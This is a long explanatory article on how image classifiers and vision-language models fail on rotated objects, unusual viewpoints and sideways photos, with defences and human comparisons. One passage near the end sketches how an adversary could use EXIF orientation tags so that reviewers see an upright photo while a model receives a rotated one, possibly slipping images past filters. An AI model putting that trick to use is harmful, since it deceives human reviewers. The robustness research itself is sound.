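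Alcorn and colleagues point out that many of the misclassified pictures are recognisable, and their examples support this, but they didn't test people on the random poses to measure how many. A person might also fail to recognise a distant van seen from below. Poses that people can't recognise don't count as adversarial, so the adversarial share must be lower than 97 percent by an unknown amount.

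A stronger network also fails far less often. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier test in which a large version of the network EfficientNet misclassified 14.5 percent of random poses. The network's training included 300 million extra images and some rotated copies. The two tests used different objects and renderings, so the figures don't measure progress directly, but the 97 percent figure is not a general failure rate for classifiers.

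### Small turns and shared failures

Alcorn and colleagues found that turns of 8 to 10 degrees could mislead the network, but they started from random poses that it happened to classify correctly, often with low confidence. Its median probability for a correct answer was 0.41. The result therefore doesn't mean that an upright bus seen from the front becomes unrecognisable when it tips by 8 degrees.

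Newer networks remain accurate near the usual pose. When Ollikka and colleagues rotated objects by 10 degrees from upright, five large networks still got between 91 and 100 percent right. The poses where small turns cause errors seem to lie further from upright. Even smaller turns may be enough to cause an error there, because 100 random draws around a full circle leave gaps and could miss them. The nearest draw is on average almost 2 degrees from the starting pose.

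Alcorn and colleagues also tested AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, and ResNet-50 on the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9. AlexNet misclassified 99.9 percent of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4 percent. AlexNet's failure rate is weak evidence of transfer between networks, because it also misclassified 99.67 percent of completely random poses of the same objects, so an adversary could have fooled it almost as often without using Inception-v3. The networks also tended to give different wrong labels. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10 percent of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 28 percent.

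The object detector YOLOv3 gives a better test, because the researchers used only 13 objects that it recognised well. It was right 94 percent of the time in ordinary views, 81 percent in random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence, and 24.5 percent in poses that had fooled Inception-v3. Difficult poses seem difficult for more than one network, though part of the gap may again come from size.

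The failures also occur in video of real objects. The researchers filmed a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles, and found frames that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, although it recognised all four objects in their usual poses.

### Training on harmful viewpoints

One defence is to add unusual poses to the training data. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet together with 1,300 misclassified pictures of each of their 30 objects. The error rate on new random poses of those objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 percent. For seven other objects from the same classes, such as a second model of a vehicle the network had trained on, it fell only from 99.81 to 89.2 percent.

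Because each class had only one 3D model, the network could learn what one particular bus looks like from below without learning much about buses in general. The researchers also suspected that the network used the plain grey background to tell the renderings from ImageNet's photographs. They thought many more 3D objects might help, but had no suitable collection to test this.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, built a collection of ten objects in each of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained on nine objects per class and kept the tenth for testing. Their method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), moves the camera around each object and trains the classifier on the views it classifies worst.

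The method needs a picture of each object from any viewpoint the search might try, so Ruan and colleagues trained a neural radiance field for each one. This model learns what colour and density to assign to each point in space from pictures taken all around the object. A program can then use the model to render the object from new angles.

Ordinary adversarial training looks for one harmful change per image. VIAT looks for a probability distribution over harmful viewpoints. With x_i(v) for the picture of object i from viewpoint v, y_i for its label, and p_i for the distribution, the problem is:

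min over θ of Σ_i max over p_i of { E[ L(θ, x_i(v), y_i) ] + λH(p_i) }

E is the average over viewpoints drawn from p_i. H is the entropy of p_i, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without that term, the search could settle on a single bad viewpoint, and training would then protect the classifier mainly against that viewpoint.

An earlier attack from the same group, ViewFool, used a single Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution around one viewpoint. Harmful viewpoints usually lie in several separate regions, however. A sofa might cause errors both from directly above and from low behind it. Ruan and colleagues therefore used a mixture of K Gaussians, in an attack they call GMVFool:

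p(u) = Σ_k ω_k N(u; μ_k, σ_k²), with v = a·tanh(u) + b

Each Gaussian k has a centre μ_k, a width σ_k and a weight ω_k. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and a and b stretch that range to fit the permitted camera positions. For training, K was 15. At each step, the program draws 100 viewpoints, measures the loss at each, and moves the Gaussians towards viewpoints with a higher loss. This requires only the network's outputs.

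Repeating the full search for every object throughout training would take too long, so after the first pass the program updates only one object per class in each round. Half of the time, it also borrows viewpoints from other objects in the same class, because the network tends to misclassify similar objects from similar angles. This keeps the training views varied, which helps prevent the network from adapting to only a few of them.

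The table gives accuracy, in percent, on ImageNet photographs of the 100 classes and on the views GMVFool found for the held-out objects.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, harmful views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, harmful views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
| With common views | 85.8 | 19.3 | 92.8 | 46.5 |
| With random views | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
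| VIAT, one Gaussian | 85.7 | 58.8 | 92.7 | 82.0 |
| VIAT, mixture | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

Viewpoint was enough to make the standard ResNet-50 fail in the 9 percent result, even though the object never became tiny. The camera started 4 units from the object and could move only about 1 unit closer or further away.

Unlike the training that Alcorn and colleagues tried, VIAT helped with objects the network had never seen, with almost no loss of accuracy on photographs. Much of the improvement probably comes from having nine objects per class. Random views of those objects, without any search, accounted for 38 of the 54 points gained by ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The search mattered more for ResNet-50, where random views accounted for about half of the improvement. Using a mixture of Gaussians instead of one added only about a point in these tests, but nearly 5 points for ResNet-50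 on views that ViewFool had found.

These scores are averages over a distribution of views that tend to cause errors. Worst-case accuracy is lower, because an adversary could pick the single worst view of each object.

### From renderings to photographs

Ruan and colleagues used GMVFool to build ImageNet-V+, a larger test with about 100,000 adversarial views of 1,000 synthetic objects. They tested 40 existing ImageNet networks on it. The best, a large vision transformer, classified 29.37 percent of the views correctly, while ViT-B/16 trained with VIAT classified 75.49 percent correctly. Networks trained to withstand pixel attacks did poorly.

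That comparison probably overstates VIAT's benefit, because the 1,000 objects in ImageNet-V+ appear to be the same 1,000 in the researchers' own collection, and VIAT's training used nine tenths of those. On the earlier ImageNet-V, which ViewFool's developers made from a different set of objects, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 28.15 to 38.96 percent. That 11-point gain is useful, but it is only about a fifth of the 51-point gain on the held-out objects.

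The gains were even smaller on real photographs. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects in uncommon poses and from uncommon viewpoints, but these were not selected to be the most harmful ones. The standard ResNet-50 classified 35.92 percent of the photographs correctly, and VIAT raised this to 37.39 percent. Training on random renderings raised it by only 0.1 percentage points. In a collection of real videos, accuracy rose from 81 to 87 percent for cameras but by less than half a percentage point for shoes.

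The standard network failed on almost two thirds of ObjectNet, which left plenty of room for improvement. The gain was small either because most of those failures have causes other than pose or because what a network learns from rendered viewpoints carries over poorly to photographs, and the result doesn't show which. Rare poses are also not the only weak point, since networks can fail on views well within the range they trained on.

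### People and networks on the same poses

Ollikka and colleagues compared humans with image classifiers on unusual poses, which earlier studies had not done. They chose 3D models from 51 ImageNet classes, each with a clear upright pose that EfficientNet recognised, and rendered 180 random rotations of each object on an empty background. From these they selected 51 images that EfficientNet had classified correctly and 45 that it had misclassified. They added 51 upright images, for a total of 147.

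For each picture, participants chose between the correct label and a wrong label that EfficientNet had ranked highly, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured squares immediately followed each picture. All 24 participants later saw the same pictures without a time limit and took about 2 seconds on average to answer. No participant saw the same object in more than one pose.

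The researchers gave the same choices to five large image-only networks and seven vision-language models. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
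| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

With enough time, people identified objects in unusual poses as accurately as in usual ones. The accuracy of the image-only networks fell by more than 30 percentage points. Even the best of them, which had trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, reached only 70.1 percent, a weak result when guessing between the two labels would average 50 percent.

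Almost half of the rotated pictures had already fooled EfficientNet, which made the selection unfair to the networks. Ollikka and colleagues therefore also scored the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had classified correctly. The image-only networks averaged 80 percent on these, compared with 54 percent, barely better than guessing, on the pictures that had fooled EfficientNet. People with unlimited time still scored close to 100 percent on the fairer set, so the gap between people and networks was smaller but didn't disappear.

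The vision-language models varied widely. Both Gemini models came close to human accuracy, while Claude 3 Opus did worse than guessing, perhaps partly because any answer outside the two options counted as wrong. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a model given the two labels can check each against the picture, as a person can. They also note that Gemini may have trained on more rotated objects, or even on these ones, since the 3D models were available online. The developers disclosed too little about the training to determine whether it did. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

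### What people gain from more time

Cutting the viewing time to 40 milliseconds lowered people's accuracy by 8 points for upright objects and by 29 points for rotated ones. With that little time, people did about as badly on unusual poses as the image-only networks. They recovered much of the lost accuracy at 150 milliseconds.

One possible reason is that the brain gathers evidence gradually, which could let it overcome a strong prior. In the fire truck example from the beginning, the prior favoured an upright boat over an upside-down truck by 900 to 1, and the image favoured the truck by 9 to 1. Four independent samples of evidence, each favouring the truck by 9 to 1, would together favour it by 6,561 to 1 and outweigh the prior. Real glimpses of one picture aren't independent, so a person would need more than four. The image-only networks process a picture once, in a fixed series of steps,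 and running the same picture through again gives the same answer.

Another possibility is feedback within the visual system. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that signals travel mainly in one direction for about the first 80 milliseconds, before later areas begin sending signals back to earlier ones. The flickering squares probably interrupt that feedback, which would explain why people did so much better at 150 milliseconds than at 40. Eye movements and help from brain areas outside the visual system probably start too late to explain that improvement, but they could contribute to the further gain with unlimited time.

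The experiment can't separate these explanations, and feedback may be how the brain gathers evidence. It does show that people take longer to recognise an object in an unusual pose. In an older experiment by the psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur, which Ollikka and colleagues cite, the time people needed to name a sketch of an everyday object increased in proportion to its tilt from upright.

Similar accuracy at 40 milliseconds doesn't mean that people and networks fail in the same way. Ollikka and colleagues compared their errors picture by picture, using a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

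κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 70 percent of the time would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of pictures by chance, so only agreement above that level suggests that their errors are related. The networks' errors matched one another's significantly more than they matched people's. The pictures EfficientNet had misclassified were also much harder for the other networks, but not for people, even under the time limit.

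### The human preference for upright

The results at 40 milliseconds suggest that people, like classifiers, expect objects to be upright, but can usually overcome this expectation with a little more time. Extra time helps less with faces. People are much worse at recognising upside-down faces than upright ones, and the difference is larger than for most other objects.

An upright portrait looks grotesque if its eyes and mouth have been turned upside down. When the whole edited picture is upside down, most viewers hardly notice anything wrong, however long they look. This is called the Thatcher effect. Neural networks trained on object recognition can show a similar effect. Experience with mostly upright examples seems a likely cause in both cases, although the human effect may also depend on processes specific to faces.

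### Details and overall shape

Some of the networks' mistakes suggest that they rely on details. They labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs resemble matches, while people who saw the picture for 40 milliseconds mostly got it right. The networks did better on a jellyfish that people confused with a lampshade, which has a similar outline, because they could use the jellyfish's fine pattern. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on structure and networks more on details, though they acknowledge that a proper test would have to vary texture and structure separately.

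Other studies have used upright pictures to test whether networks rely on an object's overall shape. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reports a 2018 experiment with 40 silhouettes, each covered with the surface texture of a different object. The network VGG-19 gave the label that matched the shape for only 5 of them. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged animal silhouettes so that the local outline stayed the same but the overall shape changed. They concluded that convolutional networks lack people's sensitivity to how the parts fit together.

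In a much larger comparison, published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. The alterations included plain black silhouettes and patches of texture with no outline, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when shown only silhouettes. Models trained on images and text were generally closer to people, but lost that advantage when the test depended on overall shape.

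In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised them easily, while most networks failed. The networks' labels for cats and butterflies included "crossword puzzle" and "chain mail", according to Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026).

Some networks are much more sensitive to overall shape than others. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 networks on pairs of pictures made from the same small patches, arranged differently to show different objects. A network got credit for a pair only if it classified both pictures correctly, so guessing among the nine categories would succeed about once in 81 tries. Vision transformers trained without labels or on images paired with text did best, apparently because they can compare distant parts of an image. This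 is compatible with the *iScience* result, since a network can be much better than others and still fall short of people.

None of these experiments showed objects in unusual poses, so they offer only indirect evidence about why such poses cause errors. Silhouettes are also an imperfect guide. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that edges and shading inside the outline also convey shape, especially from unusual viewpoints. Still, SigLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, got 84 percent of Ollikka and colleagues' unusual poses right, while the best image-only network got 70 percent. Greater sensitivity to overall shape could explain that gap, but so could differences in their training images.

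## Photographs that reach the model sideways

A photograph can reach a model sideways even though it looks upright to everyone who opens the file. This happens because photo viewers use a small piece of metadata to rotate the image, and much model code ignores that metadata. In the earlier cases, someone had to turn the picture or the object, and anyone looking at the result could see the change.

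### The orientation tag

A camera's sensor is usually wider than it is tall. When a photographer holds the camera on its side for a portrait shot, the sensor still records a wide grid of pixels, and the person lies sideways across it. Many cameras save the grid that way and add an orientation tag to the file's EXIF metadata. A photo viewer reads the tag and rotates the picture by the amount it gives, for instance 90 degrees clockwise, so that the person appears upright.

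A model gets its pictures from a loader, the code that opens a file, decodes the pixels and resizes them. Decoding leaves the pixels in the order the camera stored them. Unless a programmer has added a step that reads the orientation tag and rotates the picture, the model receives a wide image of somebody lying on their side. This differs from the image a person sees when checking the file.

Such files are common. In one part of INRIA Holidays, a public collection of holiday photographs, Shi and Gong counted 155 photos that display as portraits. Of these, 40 are stored as landscape pixels with an orientation tag.

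The tag can also be missing or wrong. ETH3D, a benchmark of scenes photographed from many positions, contains 34 sideways photos. The camera's original files tag all 34 as upright, and the copies that researchers normally use have no EXIF data, so a loader that reads tags would still pass them on sideways. One of the 812 Holidays photos has upright pixels but a tag that makes such a loader rotate them.

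Orientation tags can also affect research unrelated to rotation. Hill (2026), in *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, compares commercial image-editing systems and mentions a correction that made the study's image loading use EXIF data.

### What a few sideways photos cost

Shi and Gong tested 3D reconstruction models, not classifiers. These models use several photographs of a scene to estimate each camera's position and orientation and where the surfaces are. The experiments show that sideways photos can badly degrade the output of recent vision models, but not how often such photos would change a classifier's label.

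Each test used a set of 12 photos. In 30 scenes where all the photos were upright, the researchers picked three at random and turned them 90 degrees one way or the other. They placed every photo whole on a white square so that turning it didn't crop or stretch it.

The score, called AUC@30, compares the estimated cameras two at a time, which makes 66 pairs. For each pair there are two errors, one in the rotation between the cameras and one in the direction from one camera to the other. Let e be the larger of the two, in degrees. The score is the area under the curve that shows what share of pairs has an error below a threshold, as the threshold rises from 0 to 30 degrees, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This works out as an average over the pairs:

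AUC@30 = average of max(0, 1 − e/30)

A pair with an error of 3 degrees contributes 0.9, and a pair with an error of 30 degrees or more contributes nothing. A model given a rotated photo will also estimate a rotated camera, so Shi and Gong rotated the estimated camera back before scoring, and the models lost no points for the rotation itself.

The last column of the table shows the loss for the four ETH3D scenes that already contain sideways photos, relative to the same sets with those photos turned upright.

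| Model | Score, 30 upright scenes | Loss with three of 12 sideways | Loss with ETH3D's own sideways photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| VGGT | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| π³ | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| MapAnything | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Depth Anything 3's score fell from 0.88 to 0.52. Thirty of the 66 pairs include at least one of the three sideways photos, and if the model had got all of those wrong and done as well as before on the rest, its score would have been 0.48. But part of the drop came from pairs of upright photos, whose score fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

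In ETH3D's own sets, nearly all of Depth Anything 3's errors involved the sideways photos. Pairs that included one scored 0.02, compared with 0.75 once the researchers had turned those photos upright. With MapAnything, sideways photos also lowered the scores for pairs of upright photos in the same set, from 0.58 to 0.44. In a system that combines several pictures, one badly loaded file can therefore worsen the results for the others.

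Users get little warning of any of this. When Shi and Gong checked the five official loaders in October 2026, only MapAnything's applied the orientation tag, and the other four ignored it. The models' confidence is also a poor way to detect rotated photos. Depth Anything 3 gave a rotated photo lower confidence than an upright one from the same set in 70 percent of comparisons, and MapAnything did so in 62 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

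Published benchmark scores also hide the problem. The code that prepares ETH3D for MapAnything's benchmark uses a list of file names to identify the 34 photos and turn them upright, and Depth Anything 3's benchmark skips 33 of them.

### Naming the rotation

A vision-language model might notice that a picture is sideways and allow for it. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models can identify a picture's rotation. They collected 350 web images of people, everyday scenes and landscapes, showed each one upright and turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees counter-clockwise, and asked the model to choose among the four angles. They cropped every picture to a square, so that its shape gave no clue, and shuffled the answer letters.

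Some pictures look much the same whichever way up they are, such as a tabletop seen from directly above. An annotator discarded these and passed doubtful cases to three people, who tried the task themselves. Fifty of the doubtful pictures that were kept form a smaller, harder test with a human baseline. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy on this test when they answered directly.

| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
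|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 63 | 85 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 23 | 50 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |

Most of the proprietary models recognised upright pictures almost perfectly, and GPT-4o reached 99 percent on the larger set of 300. But a model that always answered "upright" would score 100 percent on those pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, nearly always gave that answer unless a picture was on its side, so it got 95 percent of the upright pictures right but only 3 percent of the upside-down ones. Niu and colleagues suggest that models default to "upright" because most of their training images were upright. The same prior misleads classifiers, though most of the proprietary models overcame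 it for upside-down pictures.

Sideways pictures were much harder. A model that could detect that a picture was on its side, but chose the direction at random, would average 50 percent over the 90 and 270 degree columns, and no model in the table averaged more than that.

Some models were biased towards one answer. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a sideways picture had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise, it answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 pictures turned counter-clockwise and 259 of the 300 turned clockwise. GPT-5 did much better on this two-way question, but it still got only half of the sideways pictures right in the four-way test because it often labelled them upright or upside-down.

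Part of the difficulty may lie in the words for directions. In one example, GPT-4o correctly wrote in its reasoning that the sky was on the right of the picture and the ground on the left, but then concluded that the picture had been turned 90 degrees counter-clockwise. A counter-clockwise turn would have put the sky on the left.

Giving the models extra information, such as captions, object outlines and depth maps, did not consistently help. A voting method worked better for GPT-4o. It rotates the picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, gets the model's estimate of each copy's orientation, subtracts the added rotation and takes the most common result. Suppose the picture is at 90 degrees, and the model labels upright and upside-down pictures correctly but labels every sideways picture "90". The copies are at 90, 180, 270 and 0 degrees, and the model outputs 90, 180, 90 and 0. Subtracting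 the added rotations gives 90, 90, 270 and 90, so three of the four votes are correct.

With voting, GPT-4o scored between 80 and 88 percent at every angle. The method needs four queries per picture and works only if the possible angles are known. A photograph at an arbitrary tilt would need many more copies.

The newest proprietary models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in 2025, so the scores don't cover the leading systems of late 2026.

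### Recognising what a turned picture shows

A model that can't tell how a photograph has been rotated may still recognise what is in it. For example, it might confuse clockwise with counter-clockwise but still label a sideways dog as a dog. An adversary who wants a wrong label needs the rotation to disrupt recognition, which *RotBench* doesn't measure.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) come closer in *VLM-RobustBench*, which asks vision-language models multiple-choice questions about images altered in many ways. The main results cover nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Removing the images lowered accuracy on MMBench, one of the two question sets, by 47 percentage points on average, so its questions depend heavily on them. The table shows how much some simpler changes lowered MMBench accuracy.

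| Change to the image | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mirrored top to bottom | 10.3 |
| Colours inverted, as in a negative | 10.1 |
| Mirrored left to right | 6.9 |
| Turned to greyscale | 3.2 |
| Strongly darkened | 1.6 |

Mirroring a picture top to bottom lowered the models' accuracy about six times as much as darkening it did, although the darkened picture can look far worse to a person. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have strong priors about orientation. The models still answered about 78 percent of the questions correctly on the mirrored pictures, down from 88 percent.

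The evidence for an orientation prior is weaker than the table suggests. Mirroring a picture top to bottom has the same effect as turning it upside down and then mirroring it left to right, and mirroring left to right lowered the score by 6.9 points by itself. Mirroring also reverses any writing in the picture. The researchers kept the official answers fixed, so a model that correctly says which of two objects is on the left in a picture mirrored left to right is marked wrong. Inverting the colours causes the same problem for questions about colour.

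The benchmark also included true rotations, and even the strongest rotation setting lowered scores less on average than mirroring the image top to bottom. The largest drops came from changes that had little to do with orientation. Harsh resampling lowered scores by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model, and a wavy distortion lowered them by more than 20.

These results show that a model can be much more sensitive to geometric changes than to brightness. They are weaker evidence about lighting in general, because darkening a whole picture leaves the shadows where they were, while moving a lamp changes their shape. They are also average losses under fixed changes, not worst-case losses.

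### Where the information goes missing

In most vision-language models that answer questions, an encoder turns the picture into a long list of numbers, and a language model uses those numbers to produce an answer. Either part could lose information about orientation. Several researchers have blamed the encoder, because encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with text, which seldom requires knowing which way up a picture is.

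Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, tested this explanation on four open models. For two of them, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they rotated six photographs in one-degree steps to make 180 versions of each. They then trained a linear probe, which predicts the angle from a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers, on 80 percent of a photograph's versions and tested it on the rest.

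For every photograph, the probe's predictions were within 3 degrees of the true angle on average. The full models did far worse when the researchers asked them for the angle in words. Given 180 versions of a dog picture, LLaVA-OneVision answered "90 degrees" 149 times and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 142 times. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that the encoders preserve orientation and that the models fail for some other reason.

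The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because each probe was trained and tested on only one photograph, and nearly every test angle had a training example one degree away. To do well, the probe needed only to place a picture between two almost identical ones. It would probably have done just as well if the researchers had called some other angle zero, so its success doesn't show that the encoder represents "upright" in a way that carries over between photographs.

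They also found support for this in probes trained to predict the angle of an object on a fixed background. When they rotated the background significantly, the predictions became almost random.

Gopinath and colleagues also measured how widely the encoder spreads this information. They gradually replaced the numbers for one angle with the numbers for another until the probe switched its answer. For LLaVA-OneVision, they had to replace at least 540,000 of about 3.4 million numbers. They suggest that a language model may find a signal this spread out hard to use, but they don't claim to have shown it.

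*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the loss can occur after the encoder. The researchers used strings of characters that can still be read after a half turn, such as 16, which becomes 91. Six of the nine open models they tested could read more than 90 percent of the strings in either position. When the researchers showed only the original string and asked what it would read after a half turn, no model got more than about 6 percent right.

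The models also did poorly when the researchers typed the strings as text, without any image, so the encoder can't be the only cause. Wang and colleagues then examined the internal state of Qwen3.5-VL-9B, a model from 2026. During the prediction, this state came close to the one the model had when reading the turned string, but its final answer still leaned towards the original. This is only indirect evidence about rotated photographs, because imagining a turn is a different task from recognising a picture that is already sideways.

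In more direct experiments, Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 photographs, and its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from 5 percent to about 80. The model had probably been receiving some signal that it hadn't learned to use. The same training failed for sideways pictures, where accuracy at 90 degrees rose whenever accuracy at 270 degrees fell, and vice versa. Niu and colleagues suspect a limit in the encoder.

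The language side therefore seems responsible for at least part of the failure. The cause is still unknown for the two sideways directions. The pictures usually contain enough information to tell these directions apart, since much smaller networks built only to find which way is up can do so almost every time.

### Turning photographs upright again

Reading the tag solves the problem when the tag is present and correct. But turning the photos upright can create another problem, because a set that was all landscape becomes a mixture of shapes. Four of the five loaders that Shi and Gong tested then crop or stretch the photos to a single shape.

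Shi and Gong measured the effect on sets in which three photos represented portrait shots stored sideways. Turning these photos upright raised Depth Anything 3's score from 0.48 to 0.75 when each model used its official loader. It lowered π³'s score from 0.80 to 0.66, because π³'s loader stretches every photo to the shape of the first one. They recommend padding the photos with a border instead.

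Without a reliable tag, software has to work out the orientation from the picture. An orientation classifier is a network that chooses among the four quarter turns. A gravity estimator predicts which direction in the picture is down. The table shows the percentage of photos that were upright after each tested program processed them.

| Program | Upright photos left alone | Sideways photos corrected | Upside-down photos corrected |
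|---|---|---|---|
| check_orientation (classifier) | 97 | 98 | 96 |
| deep-image-orientation-detection (classifier) | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| G3T (gravity estimator) | 100 | 97 | 15 |

The classifiers' 3 to 5 percent error rate on upright photos matters because most photos are upright. Suppose 100 photos in a collection of 10,000 are sideways. The better classifier would correct 98 of them but wrongly turn about 297 upright ones, leaving about 299 photos in the wrong orientation instead of 100. It reduces the number of wrongly oriented photos only if more than about 3 percent are sideways to begin with. In Shi and Gong's tests, using either classifier on sets with no rotated photos lowered every reconstruction model's score by 0.03 to 0.06.

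The gravity estimator rotated none of the 407 upright photos, and for sideways photos it recovered 84 to 98 percent of the accuracy the models had lost. This makes it the safest choice if upside-down photos are rare. It corrected so few upside-down photos that Shi and Gong advise checking for them separately.

### Accidents and attacks

Shi and Gong describe only accidental failures. Researchers have deliberately rotated images sent to a commercial service since at least 2019, when Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested Google's image-labelling service in *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*. They had only black-box access, and sent the service 100 street photographs, rotating each through a full circle in steps of 3 degrees. Small rotations reduced the number of high-confidence labels, and after large rotations the service no longer returned most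 of the labels it had given the upright photograph.

However, many of the label changes were mild. Rotating one picture by 120 degrees changed its label from "landmark" to "architecture", which is vaguer but not wrong. The researchers counted related labels as errors, so their measure overstates how often the service was wrong.

As a defence, Apte and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 41,372 street photographs to predict the angle that would make a picture upright. It sometimes left pictures exactly upside down, so they ran each corrected picture through it again. The service then returned mostly the original labels. They also say rotation could get inappropriate images past automatic filters, but they cite another source for this and didn't test it.

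Their attack rotated the visible picture and didn't use the orientation tag. An adversary could in principle store the pixels sideways or upside down and add a tag that cancels the rotation. A person reviewing the file would see an ordinary upright photo, while a loader that ignores the tag would give the model the rotated one. The EXIF standard allows only eight orientations, four rotations in 90-degree steps with or without mirroring, so an adversary could quickly try them all. Neither Shi and Gong nor Apte and colleagues report anyone doing this.

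The trick would fail against a loader that applies the tag, because the model would then receive the same picture that the reviewer sees. If a system ignores tags and relies on a gravity estimator like G3T, the adversary would probably do best to store the picture upside down.

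## Bump or dent: the assumption that light comes from above

A picture's orientation can mislead people too. In the crater illusion, a crater in a satellite photograph can look like a hill if the sunlight comes from the bottom of the picture. Turning the picture upside down usually makes it look like a crater again. People often can't tell a bump from a dent by shading alone, so they rely on the light-from-above prior, a tendency to read ambiguous shading as if the light came from overhead.

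### Why the shading is ambiguous

Take a surface seen head-on, with x pointing right in the picture, y pointing up and z pointing towards the viewer. The height h(x, y) is how far each point sticks out towards the viewer. If p is the slope of h in the x direction and q its slope in the y direction, the arrow of length 1 at right angles to the surface, called the normal, is:

n = (−p, −q, 1) / √(1 + p² + q²)

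A matt surface scatters light evenly, so its brightness doesn't depend on where the viewer stands. With ρ for the share of light it reflects and l for an arrow of length 1 pointing towards the light:

brightness = ρ · max(0, n·l), where n·l = (−p·l_x − q·l_y + l_z) / √(1 + p² + q²)

The maximum with zero is there because a surface facing away from the light receives none.

Replacing h with −h turns every bump into a dent. This reverses the signs of p and q but leaves the square root unchanged. If the light's sideways components, l_x and l_y, also change sign, the reversals cancel in each product. Every point then keeps the same brightness, provided neither surface casts shadows on itself.

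Suppose the sides of a bump have a slope of 0.5 and the light is at (0, 0.6, 0.8), partly above and partly in front. On the bump's upper side, the height falls as y increases, so q = −0.5 and the brightness is ρ(0.3 + 0.8)/√1.25 = 0.98ρ. On the lower side, q = 0.5 and the brightness is ρ(−0.3 + 0.8)/√1.25 = 0.45ρ. The same calculation with light from below, at (0, −0.6, 0.8), gives the other rows of the table.

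| Surface and light | Upper side | Lower side |
|---|---|---|
| Bump lit from above | 0.98ρ | 0.45ρ |
| Dent lit from below | 0.98ρ | 0.45ρ |
| Bump lit from below | 0.45ρ | 0.98ρ |
| Dent lit from above | 0.45ρ | 0.98ρ |

A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below produce the same picture. Turning it upside down gives the picture in the last two rows, so a viewer who always assumes overhead light sees a bump before the turn and a dent after it.

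In the fire truck example, a network could have overcome its prior by getting better at telling trucks from boats. That can't help here, because the image fits both explanations equally well. For a disk that is bright at the top, Bayes' rule reduces to:

P(bump) / P(dent) = [prior for bumps × prior for light from above] / [prior for dents × prior for light from below]

If bumps and dents are equally common and light comes from above nine times as often as from below, a patch that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom is nine times as likely to be a bump as a dent.

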